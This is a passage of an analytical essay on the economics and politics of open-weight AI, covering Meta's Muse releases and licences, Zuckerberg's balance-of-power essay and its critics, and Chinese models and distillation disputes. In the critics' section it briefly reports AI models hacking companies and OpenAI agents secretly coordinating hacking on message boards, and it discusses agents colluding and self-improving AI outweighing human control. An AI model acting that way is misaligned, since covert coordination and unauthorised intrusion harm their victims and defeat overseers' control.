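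**State policy** is another. A government may want a model that works well in its national language, or one that a foreign supplier cannot switch off. The Swiss consortium's fully open model is one such public effort. Governments can also support open models without building any, for instance by giving developers cheap access to public supercomputers. Officials who pay for a model may want a say in what it will discuss.

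**Philanthropy** paid for OpenAI's first years, but the roughly $135 million donated would cover little more than a day of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski still includes donations in his proposal for a "research commons", alongside public money and help from companies. He puts the full cost of a new version of a frontier model in the billions and concedes that even a well-funded commons could not match the biggest labs' budgets. He hopes that having less money would push its researchers towards designs and safety methods that the labs have overlooked. That could happen, and cheaper ideas have sometimes beaten expensive ones, but it is too uncertain to plan around. The labs could also apply any successful idea with far more compute.

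**Taxation** is the usual way to pay for a public good such as basic science. Taxpayers don't need a motive to contribute because the law requires it. Matching Anthropic's compute spending of about $40 billion a year would cost roughly $120 a year for each person in the United States. That is a lot of money, but a rich country could afford it. The harder problem is that people everywhere could use a model that only one country's taxpayers had paid for, so each government would prefer that another pay first. Countries could agree to share the cost, but they might then want to keep the model from countries that had not paid.

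**Volunteer effort** produced much of Linux, and it is the source of money that fits AI worst, because it isn't money. Programmers could write Linux on computers they already had. Tadepalli uses a simple model, originally Ryan Greenblatt's, that shows how far extra people can make up for missing hardware. It makes the rate of progress in AI software proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

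By this formula, a project with a hundredth of a lab's research compute would need about 43 times as much research labour to keep up. The exponents are rough guesses, but the formula may understate the volunteers' disadvantage, because research labour now includes work done by AI models, and the labs have the strongest models and the chips to run many copies. The project would also need a way to do the final training run. Volunteers can offer their own computers for that, but linking them together raises technical problems.

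### Whether falling costs will solve the problem

Many supporters of open AI would reply that the expense is temporary. Chips get faster, programmers find more efficient methods, and last year's secrets leak. A university should soon be able to afford a model that only a giant company can afford today.

Any fixed level of ability becomes affordable to more people over time. Many more people can afford to run gpt-oss than could have afforded to run the weaker GPT-3 in 2020. Axios reports that the cost of a given amount of compute is falling steeply.

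But total spending has gone up, because developers use each saving to train better models and customers find more uses for them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) includes an estimate that the world's capacity to generate AI output is growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox, after a nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

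The cost of matching an existing model can fall while the cost of building the newest one rises. Suppose, for example, that a frontier run costs $1 billion today and that the cost of matching any given model falls by two thirds each year. In three years, someone could reproduce today's model for about $37 million. If the cost of a frontier run meanwhile rises at the historical rate of 2.4 times a year, the newest model will cost about $13.8 billion. The university could then afford to reproduce today's model, but it would be further from affording the newest model than it is now.

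So falling costs would give almost everyone access to useful but somewhat older AI. That is enough for many purposes, and a company could not charge much for abilities that people can get for free. But free models do less to limit whoever holds the newest model, if it can do valuable work that older ones cannot. Their effect depends on how far behind they are and how much customers will pay for the difference.

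The reply would be much stronger if spending at the frontier stopped growing, since cheaper methods would then let others catch up. That could happen. Epoch AI found that the capital spending of five large technology companies was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They cannot overspend like this indefinitely without borrowing or raising money elsewhere. For now, lenders seem willing to lend, at least to Anthropic.

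Anthropic is betting that a lead will become more valuable. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as a plan to use AI to build better AI, with a warning that the business will lose to its rivals if it fails. If the plan works, the company with the most chips will also have the most and best researchers, and training last year's model cheaply will do little to help rivals catch up.

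## Meta: a company that gave models away, stopped and began again

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, can afford to give models away because it makes its money from advertising, which brought in about $160 billion in 2024. It published the weights of its main language models from 2023 to 2025 but kept their successor closed in April 2026. It began publishing again that August with two open models, the larger on stricter terms.

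### From Llama to Muse

Meta released Llama, its first widely used language model, in February 2023. It gave the weights only to approved researchers, but someone posted them online within about a week. That July, Meta published Llama 2 under a licence that let most companies use it commercially.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made his fullest case for this policy in a July 2024 post that called open source "necessary for a positive AI future" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He argued that it would bring AI's benefits to more people and keep power from concentrating in a few companies.

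But Llama "ultimately underwhelmed Silicon Valley", Griffin and Wagner (2026) write in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*. After a disappointing fourth version in April 2025, Zuckerberg hired a new research team led by Alexandr Wang. That July he published a short letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, about AI far beyond human ability. He still wanted to share the benefits of such AI as widely as possible, but warned that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

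The new team's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. It was Meta's first model without open weights, as The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* points out. Zuckerberg said at the time that the Muse family would include new open source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

Meta released its next open model, Muse Glimmer, on August 10, 2026, the day Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay on how to distribute superintelligence. The model has 30 billion parameters and is small enough to run on a personal computer. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta trained it by distillation from the closed Muse Spark. Meta also promised the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), and released them on October 15 as Muse Spark Open. By then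 1.2 was no longer Meta's best model. Mixpeek dates version 1.3 to September 2, and Meta had announced the much stronger Muse Wonder only days before it released the 1.2 weights. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wang gave security and performance as the reasons for keeping Wonder proprietary.

| Model | Date | Weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
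| Llama | February 2023 | Approved researchers only | Non-commercial research |
| Llama 2 to Llama 4 | July 2023 – April 2025 | Open | Meta's own licence, with limits |
| Muse Spark, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 | April – September 2026 | Closed | Access through Meta |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | Closed | Proprietary |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Open | Meta's own licence, with stricter limits |

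Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says it runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 816 of the combined 1,024 gigabytes. A small firm or a hobbyist with money to spend could buy this setup, but most users will probably rent access from one of the seven outside services that offered the model on the day of release.

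The model is strong, but people can download stronger ones. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, ranks it well ahead of any other American open-weight model but behind two from Chinese companies, GLM-5.3 (released in August) and Kimi K3 (released in July).

### The business case for a free model

In 2002 the programmer Joel Spolsky observed that clever companies try to turn the complements of their products into cheap commodities, much as a carmaker would like petrol to be cheap. AI complements Meta's business. If good models are cheap, people can make more videos for Instagram, small businesses can produce more adverts, and Meta can improve the systems that choose which videos and adverts each person sees.

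Meta also wanted to avoid depending on someone else's model. It reaches most of its users through phones whose rules Apple and Google set, and in early 2022 it estimated that one change to Apple's privacy rules would cost it about $10 billion in sales that year. In his 2024 post, Zuckerberg cited his experience with Apple as a reason to want open AI. He added that Meta, unlike its closed rivals, did not earn its money by selling access to models, so publishing them did not reduce its revenue.

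The decision comes down to a simple comparison. Meta gains by publishing a model if

B > S + R

where B is what the rest of its business gains when outsiders use the model, S is the profit it gives up on selling access, and R is the damage from helping its competitors. The cost of training does not appear because Meta needs the model for its own apps and would pay for it anyway.

In 2024, S was close to zero. Meta kept R down with a clause in the Llama licence that required the largest companies to ask for permission. For Llama 4, the threshold was 700 million monthly users, according to the licence text that IntuitionLabs cites. Few companies apart from Meta's direct rivals have that many.

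Both drawbacks are greater now. Meta began selling access to Muse Spark in July 2026, so it can lose paying customers by giving copies away. Its best model is also much closer to the frontier than Llama 4 was. Lambert ranks Muse Wonder behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on the usual tests, level with models from OpenAI and Google. If Meta published it, the company would give up a lot of potential revenue and reveal a great deal to competitors.

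Giving away Muse Spark Open cost Meta much less, because better Chinese models were already free and Meta could not have charged much for its own for long. Meta may also benefit a lot from the release, because Lambert finds that developers adopt Western open models far more readily than Chinese ones of the same size and ability. This reasoning would lead a company to give away models that others can already match and keep its best one closed, as Meta did in October.

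The other possible explanation is safety, which would lead to much the same behaviour because the strongest model is also likely to be the most dangerous. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and reported that it met the company's thresholds for release. We can't tell from the pattern of releases which motive mattered more for Wonder. But the licence on Muse Spark Open shows that Meta was thinking about money, because its revenue limit has no obvious safety purpose.

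Meta can also make AI cheaper without opening its models. *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes how Meta undercut most comparable models with the closed Muse Spark 1.1, while Zuckerberg complained of other labs' "very high margins". Advertising revenue lets Meta charge less than rivals that depend on income from their models. Customers benefit from the low price, but Meta can raise it later, and without the weights they can't run the model themselves.

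Open releases depend on Meta's circumstances too. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributes Meta's return to open weights to a surge in the cost of running AI and to businesses that wanted more control over their models. Fortune suggests that Meta was trying to regain momentum and stand out from OpenAI and Anthropic. These are good reasons to publish models in 2026, but they could easily disappear, and Meta's licences don't oblige it to publish another. When Meta changed course, developers who had built products on Llama 4 could keep using it, but they waited about sixteen months for another general-purpose model from Meta that they could download.

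### The Muse Spark Open licence

Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence lets people do almost anything with the model. Meta wrote its own licence for Muse Spark Open, with what it calls "limited commercial terms". Lambert picks out four conditions in that licence.

A company that uses the model in a product must display the words "Built with Muse". Meta had a similar rule for Llama, and Lambert says almost no one complies with such rules.

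A company with revenue of more than $20 million a month needs a separate licence from Meta. The limit applies to the company's total revenue, so a supermarket chain that put the model into a shopping assistant would need permission even if the assistant earned nothing. It could still use the model internally, for research or for its own staff. The old Llama threshold affected a few very large companies, but thousands of companies earn more than $240 million a year. A start-up could build its product on the model for free and then have to negotiate with Meta just as it became successful, though it could threaten to switch to another open model.

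Lambert explains that other developers use similar clauses to get a share of what hosting companies earn from their models. A host that owes Meta a fee has to charge customers enough to cover it, so competition cannot push the price down to the cost of running the model. The fee lets the developer recover some of what it spent on training.

Everyone who uses the model must also accept a policy that rules out certain uses. All these conditions extend to modified versions and to the model's outputs. Lambert thinks this makes it unclear whether anyone can safely train another model on Muse Spark Open's outputs. In his August essay, Zuckerberg asks the US government to protect distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", although Meta's licence attaches conditions to learning from its own model.

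The licence does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, because the use policy rules out some purposes and the revenue limit makes some companies ask for permission. The labelling requirement is probably a smaller obstacle, since the Initiative has approved at least one software licence that requires a visible credit. IntuitionLabs notes that releases consisting only of weights also fail the definition's requirement on training data, which no licence can satisfy by itself. Choosing Apache 2.0 for Muse Glimmer therefore doesn't satisfy it.

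The practical effect of the restrictions is uncertain. If Henderson and Lemley are right that weights have no copyright, Meta probably could not enforce its conditions against someone who got the model's outputs from a third party. Lambert points out that no court has tested the licence and expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations. Small developers will mostly ignore the licence, but the large companies Meta wants to charge have lawyers who will read it.

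### Zuckerberg's balance of power

In Meta's August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg argues that spreading AI is safer as well as fairer. Many AI researchers hope to make a superintelligent system safe by giving it good values, which is known as alignment. Zuckerberg thinks this cannot work for a single system that serves everyone, because people disagree about what is good and it would have to favour some people's values over others'. He writes that there is "no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence".

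He proposes relying on rivalry instead. In a democracy, people and institutions with competing interests restrain one another, and he expects AI agents working for different people to do the same.

His main example is a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, that person could win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, both sides would be well represented, and the courts would be fairer than they are today, when the richer party can often hire better counsel. He makes similar arguments about hacking and business. One person with superhuman hacking skill could break into almost any system, but if everyone had that skill, they would use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. One company with superintelligence would outcompete the rest, but if every company had it, there would be more competition and invention.

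The lawyer example is persuasive because a court already has a judge and rules that neither side controls. But the example also assumes that both sides get equally good help. Zuckerberg plans to offer a free service and auction extra computing power. A wealthy litigant could therefore have a superintelligent lawyer work on a case for weeks, while the opponent's free one worked for a few minutes. That might still be better than the present situation, but the two sides would not be evenly matched.

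Hacking is a harder case because an attacker needs only one weakness, while a defender has to fix them all. Zuckerberg argues that defenders must therefore have more resources. He proposes that labs give the government early versions of their models so its engineers can repair critical systems before anyone else has the finished ones. This is a sensible precaution, but it gives up some of the equality his argument started from. The police and the army would have more computing power than everyone else and sometimes better models, and citizens would have to trust them not to misuse either.

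He is least convincing on biological weapons. He observes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He recommends controlling physical materials and approving new treatments faster, and he would adjust the strategy if harmful cases appeared. That would work for future models, but Meta could not recall weights it had already published.

### The exception for AI that improves itself

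Zuckerberg concedes that his balance could fail if an AI system learned to improve itself. Such a system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same electricity. It could then outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's computing power.

The fraction could be very small. Suppose the system has a share s of the world's compute and uses it k times as efficiently as everyone else. It outweighs the rest if

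k × s > 1 − s, or s > 1 / (k + 1)

With Zuckerberg's figure of k = 100, the system needs just under 1% of the world's compute. Several companies could supply that much.

He suggests two ways to keep a balance. Several labs might reach self-improvement at about the same time and check one another, though he doubts that anyone could count on their systems to be benevolent. Or Meta, other labs and cloud companies could build so much capacity that most of it serves people's own goals, even after the companies devote enough to self-improvement to stay competitive.

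The same arithmetic shows a problem with the second idea. If people direct 90% of the world's compute and self-improving AI gets 10%, the AI has the equivalent of 10 units of compute (100 × 0.10) against people's 0.9. Controlling most of the hardware helps only if people's own AI also gets the more efficient methods. Zuckerberg says that competitors copy innovations within months, which would help, but he also calls a two-month lead "incredibly valuable". The essay promises "some open source models" but doesn't mention publishing methods for making them more efficient. Publishing an older model's weights would do little to close such a gap.

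He also argues that billions of people will adopt personal agents only if they trust them, so widespread adoption would show that someone had solved alignment. But people often trust software that turns out to have serious flaws. An agent could be pleasant and reliable in daily use and still behave badly in a situation its users had never seen.

### Balance among users and balance over the system

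Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, replied to Zuckerberg the same day in a post called "Zuck's Version of 'The Future is for Everyone' Has a Few Small Issues…". According to Shimabukuro (2026), Goertzel agrees with the stated goal of widely distributed AI but distinguishes between a balance of power among the users of a system and a balance of power over the system itself. If everyone's personal agent runs on Meta's machines under Meta's licence, Meta has distributed access but kept power over the system, an arrangement Goertzel compares to "home ownership in a company town".

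Meta could change what every agent will do, raise the price or close an account. The agents' owners could not outvote it, even if they were evenly matched with one another. Goertzel also notes that "everyone" has exceptions, since Zuckerberg supports export controls and privileged access for American defence and intelligence agencies.

His objection applies fully to the hosted agents that are Zuckerberg's main plan. It is weaker against Muse Spark Open, because people who run the weights on their own computers don't need Meta's permission from day to day, though they still depend on Meta for the next version. Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, extends the argument to hardware and contends that empowerment for all will never happen if Meta and a few other companies monopolise computing power. Zuckerberg's remedy for self-improving AI would let those companies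 decide how much computing power people get.

Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future also thinks open source AI is important. But he told Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, that if everyone used Meta's systems, even fully open ones, only Meta would benefit. He wants support for open AI that does not depend on corporate interests.

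Zuckerberg partly anticipates these objections. He writes that neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker on releasing superintelligence, and he has given Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and check that each model meets them. This limits his discretion, but only modestly. His shares carry a majority of the votes, so he can replace directors who disagree with him. The directors' new power also covers only safety, so they cannot require Meta to release a model it would rather keep.

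### The replies about control

Other critics think people should worry about controlling AI before they worry about how it is distributed. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, pointed out to Chan and Ortutay that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies on at least three occasions. He asked why Meta thought it "or anyone" could control something far more capable. He wants governments to pause the development of advanced AI and to favour tools that people can control.

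Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* makes a similar case. The columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, accuses Zuckerberg of redefining safety as a matter of who has power, when the more urgent problem is whether anyone can control the systems at all. He compares superintelligence to the dragons in a television fantasy series, whose owners never thought of making the world safer by giving everyone a dragon. He also notes that many of the essay's proposals would help Meta's business, including faster data centre construction and legal protection for distillation.

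Zuckerberg's self-interest doesn't make him wrong, but the objection about control is serious. His argument depends on agents doing what their owners want. If they don't, a million agents belonging to a million people may not balance one another, because they could share the same flaw or work together. Shortly before Zuckerberg published his essay, OpenAI's agents had secretly used message boards to coordinate their hacking.

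Those were closed models on their developer's own machines, so keeping weights private is not enough to keep AI under control. But a closed developer can at least shut down a misbehaving model if it notices in time. Zuckerberg would reply that a lab that trains a powerful model and keeps it for itself is more dangerous, because nobody else has anything to match it. Aguirre's pause would avoid both dangers while it lasted, but governments that are competing to lead in AI would have to agree to it. Zuckerberg also warns that delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign models get ahead.

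## DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai: near-frontier models from China

When Meta kept its best model closed in April 2026, developers could already download strong models from China. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, drew the world's attention in January 2025 with the release of R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. By September 2025, people had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times, more than any other open-weight model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek put the cost of turning an existing model into R1 at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the existing model. Those figures exclude the cost of earlier experiments.

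Other Chinese companies soon published strong models. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* explains that once good reasoning was cheap and free to copy, businesses found it practical to build their own models. Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi chatbot, published Kimi K2 in July 2025 and the much stronger K3 a year later. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, published GLM-5.3 in August 2026.

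Moonshot then trained K3 further and began selling access to the result, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on October 23. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it 55, second only to Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Three other leading closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each scored 53. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) noted that no open-weight model had scored so well against the frontier before. Moonshot had promised the weights by November 4, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed their release a day later.

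### Use by American companies

The most detailed account of American use of these models is *Beijing's AI Playbook*, which the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published on November 20, 2026. A press release from the House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), describes an inquiry into where the models came from, how their developers trained them and whether American companies had a cheap, capable domestic alternative.

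Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. They handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer.

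Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on one of Moonshot's Kimi models. The public found out only because an independent developer recognised it. Cursor's executives said Kimi had done best in their tests, and Quartz cites a report that the finished product cost about a tenth as much as Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

The committees also found that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading website for open models over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models, were all Chinese, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Both measures are crude. Someone who downloads a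 model may never use it, while Airbnb can serve all its guests from a single download. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so cheap models probably do better there than in the wider market.

### How distillation works

Chinese developers may have caught up partly by learning from American models. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. With a closed teacher, distillation works roughly as follows.

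1. The developer collects a large set of prompts, such as maths problems, programming tasks and legal questions.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with any written reasoning the teacher shows.
3. It throws out the bad answers. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, and another model can grade an essay.
4. It trains the student to predict the saved answers, one token at a time.

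In the last step, the training software adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student gave that token, given everything before it. A token in the teacher's answer adds 2.3 to the loss if the student gave it a probability of 0.1, but only 0.1 if the probability was 0.9. After training on enough examples, the student tends to answer much as the teacher would, even on prompts that nobody sent to the teacher.

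The developer doesn't need to see the teacher's weights or know how it was trained, but it does need a capable student to begin with. US agencies accuse Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, and even ten billion would be one part in 3,000 of the 30 trillion tokens assumed for the training run costed earlier. Distillation therefore cannot replace that initial training. It shortens the later stages, where developers teach a model to reason, use tools and write good code, and where good examples are expensive to produce.

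### The accusations and the replies

OpenAI accused DeepSeek in January 2025 of improperly building its model on ChatGPT, and Anthropic accused three Chinese companies in February 2026 (冯, 2026, *中方反驳美“AI蒸馏”指责*). In July 2026, the White House technology official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Several researchers replied that there was no public evidence for the allegation and pointed to the technical innovations in Moonshot's Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

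The NSA, CISA and FBI set out a fuller case on September 8 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai used it on American models in breach of the owners' terms, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They say this distillation is the core of the companies' development rather than a supplement. They also call DeepSeek's published training costs misleading because the figures omit the cost of the data it obtained through distillation.

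The advisory names the models that each company allegedly copied, but some entries are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 a month later. DeepSeek kept updating both R1 and V3 that year, so the agencies may have treated several versions as one. Moonshot's list includes the smaller gpt-oss model, whose Apache 2.0 licence permits distillation.

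DeepSeek says R1's success did not depend on training with rivals' outputs. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), but also defended distillation as common practice and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. An Bo, an AI professor in Singapore quoted by 冯, objected to the word "core" and argued that the public evidence shows Chinese companies using fewer chips, lower numerical precision and better designs to reach similar results.

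Large-scale distillation probably took place. OpenAI and Anthropic can see the traffic on their own services, and the ministry would be unlikely to defend the technique if Chinese companies had no use for it. The evidence that distillation was the core of these companies' work is much weaker. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot AI attributes the model's gains to a large increase in reinforcement learning. When a model is trained to write working code, its output can be tested, so it can become better than the model it was distilled from.

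### Depending on a closed frontier

Distillation weakens the argument that cheap Chinese models prove all frontier models could be free. A follower that trains its model on the leader's answers has a smaller fixed cost to recover, because the leader has already paid to find out what works. If followers copied each new model within weeks and gave the copy away, investors would have little reason to pay for the next frontier model, and followers would have less to copy.

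How serious this is depends on what would happen if the leaders stopped. Followers that can train good models by themselves would keep going, though more slowly and at greater expense, while a company that did little besides copying could not. K3.1 Pro's scores suggest that Moonshot could keep going.

Closed developers can also make copying harder. The agencies advise them to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, and outsiders cannot distill a model that a lab keeps for its own staff. Open developers' access to the frontier therefore depends partly on decisions by the companies whose power they are supposed to limit.

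Americans have begun to depend on Chinese work in turn. Anysphere started from the weights of a Moonshot model, so it did not have to pay for that model's initial training.

### Why Chinese companies publish weights

Like Meta in 2024, a Chinese company that wants foreign customers often loses few sales by publishing its models. Airbnb might well refuse to send its guests' messages to servers in China at any price, but it can run Qwen on American servers. The House committees found that doing so greatly reduces the risk of customers' data reaching China. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* places openness, alongside performance, near the top of what people consider in a model.

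Use by outsiders also improves the product. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements and then to further adoption. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, the largest family of such versions on Hugging Face. Alibaba also sells cloud computing, so like Meta it has another business that can benefit.

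Chinese companies have also lacked the chips to serve everyone who wants their models, because US-led restrictions keep the most advanced chips out of China. Moonshot had to ration access soon after it released K2.5 in early 2026. Some business customers offered to commit tens of millions of dollars for priority, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). When a company cannot serve a customer itself, it loses nothing if an American host does. The shortage also affected the models' design. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* explains that many Chinese developers chose designs that use only some of a model's weights for each token, which makes the model cheaper to run.

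DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a different reason in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He described open source as more cultural than commercial. He said engineers take pride in seeing others build on their work, and a company that publishes earns respect and attracts talent. OpenAI, too, had valued openness for hiring until it had a product to sell. Liang also thought a closed model would protect a company only briefly, because rivals would catch up.

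The Chinese state has its own reasons to favour open release. China Policy, a newsletter, cites two articles in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal. In one, from February 2025, the engineer Gao Wen attributed DeepSeek's popularity to its openness, which let developers adapt its models without paying the full cost of training. The other, a report from May 2026, praised open source as a way to spread costs and "concentrate collective force". Both appeared after R1's success, so at least some of the official enthusiasm followed the companies' choice to release their models openly rather than causing it.

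### The House committees' claim about dependence

The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China argue that Beijing's strategy is to support cheap open models until foreign companies rely on them, then raise the price or restrict the supply. They compare this to the spread of Huawei's cheap telecoms equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove.

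| Claim | Evidence the committees cite |
|---|---|
| American companies use Chinese models widely | Documents, briefings and written answers from three companies; download figures |
| Chinese developers copied American models' abilities | The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI |
| American firms sell Chinese labs about $500 million of training data a year | A Forbes report, which the committees do not present as confirmed |
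| Beijing wants its open models to have influence abroad | A State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence" |
| Beijing wants foreigners to become dependent | State-academy researchers who wrote of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding"; low prices, state funding and stricter licences |

The evidence of use is solid, though three companies are too few to show how common it is. The claim about intent is harder to establish. Researchers at a state academy may describe a policy without having helped make it, and a company might cut prices to win customers without Beijing asking it to. The committees also cite Chinese military tenders that specify DeepSeek and other open models. These show that the army finds the models useful, but anyone can download the models, so the tenders are weak evidence of a plan to trap foreign buyers.

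State money is involved, but it is hard to say how much it explains. China Mobile, a state-owned company, joined a $2 billion investment in Moonshot in May 2026. The investment arm of Meituan, a private delivery company, led the investment, and Alibaba and Tencent took part, according to Aesop Academy (2026). Heavy losses also occur outside China, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts show.

DoorDash's answers suggest that dependence on any one model is usually mild. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could stop using most of the others almost immediately. A company that has kept its prompts and test data can often try another model the same day, whereas Huawei's customers had to replace equipment on their towers.

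A foreign model could still cause problems in use. The committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. A company could easily miss this if it tests a model only on ordinary tasks, and it can't test for it if it doesn't know which model a product uses. The committees propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models a product contains. With such a list, Cursor's customers would have known where Composer 2 came from.

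The chairmen also propose keeping Chinese models out of federal systems and the riskiest parts of critical infrastructure. Their main remedy for dependence on Chinese open models, however, is to support American open-weight developers. Mark Montgomery, a security expert quoted in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), expects companies to choose the lower price and ignore the risk unless America competes.

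### Stricter licences and higher prices

Moonshot has tightened its terms as its sales have grown. The K2 licence of July 2025 let anyone use the model commercially, but a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the model's name. When Moonshot released the K3 weights on July 27, 2026, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company no longer called the licence a modified MIT licence and had added a clause about hosting.

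Under that clause, a company that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over twelve months. The clause exempts companies that use K3 only internally or build it into a particular feature of their own product. A large travel company could therefore put K3 in its customer assistant without negotiating, though it might have to display the name. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open is stricter on this point.

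The rule still affects most users indirectly, through the companies that host the model. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up 1.56 terabytes, too much for the pair of Apple desktops that can run Muse Spark Open. Outlook Business reports that analysts expect few users to run K3 themselves. Everyone else needs a host, and the newsletter Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

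Moonshot has sought up to 30% of the revenue Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from K3, though Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants* reported that the talks were at an early stage. A host that paid Moonshot 30% of its K3 revenue would have to charge about 1.43 times its other costs to break even (1 ÷ 0.7).

Moonshot's prices have risen too. It charged less than a dollar per million tokens of input for K2.6, a smaller model from earlier in 2026. K3.1 Pro costs $2 for input and $10 for output, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The chairmen describe such increases as the stage at which China starts to profit from dependence on its models. They also look like what an ordinary start-up does once it has found paying customers. Moonshot's annualized revenue passed $100 million in March and $200 million in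 April, so it now has more sales to lose by letting others host its models without paying it.

### What a supplier can take back

The Chinese government may decide whether these companies can keep releasing open models. In the summer of 2026, officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including open ones, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Its anonymous sources said the limits might apply only to future models and might never take effect. At a roundtable that May, legal experts had proposed letting developers publish basic tools after a simple filing, reviewing more advanced ones for security, and keeping the most sensitive models inside China or unpublished. Moonshot and Z.ai have since published K3, GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro, so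 no general ban had stopped them by November.

A government or developer can withhold the next model, close a hosted service, raise its price or attach stricter terms to a new version, but it cannot delete weights from other people's computers. The K3 licence has no clause that lets Moonshot end it or change its terms later, and a Chinese export ban would not stop an American host that already had the weights from running the model.

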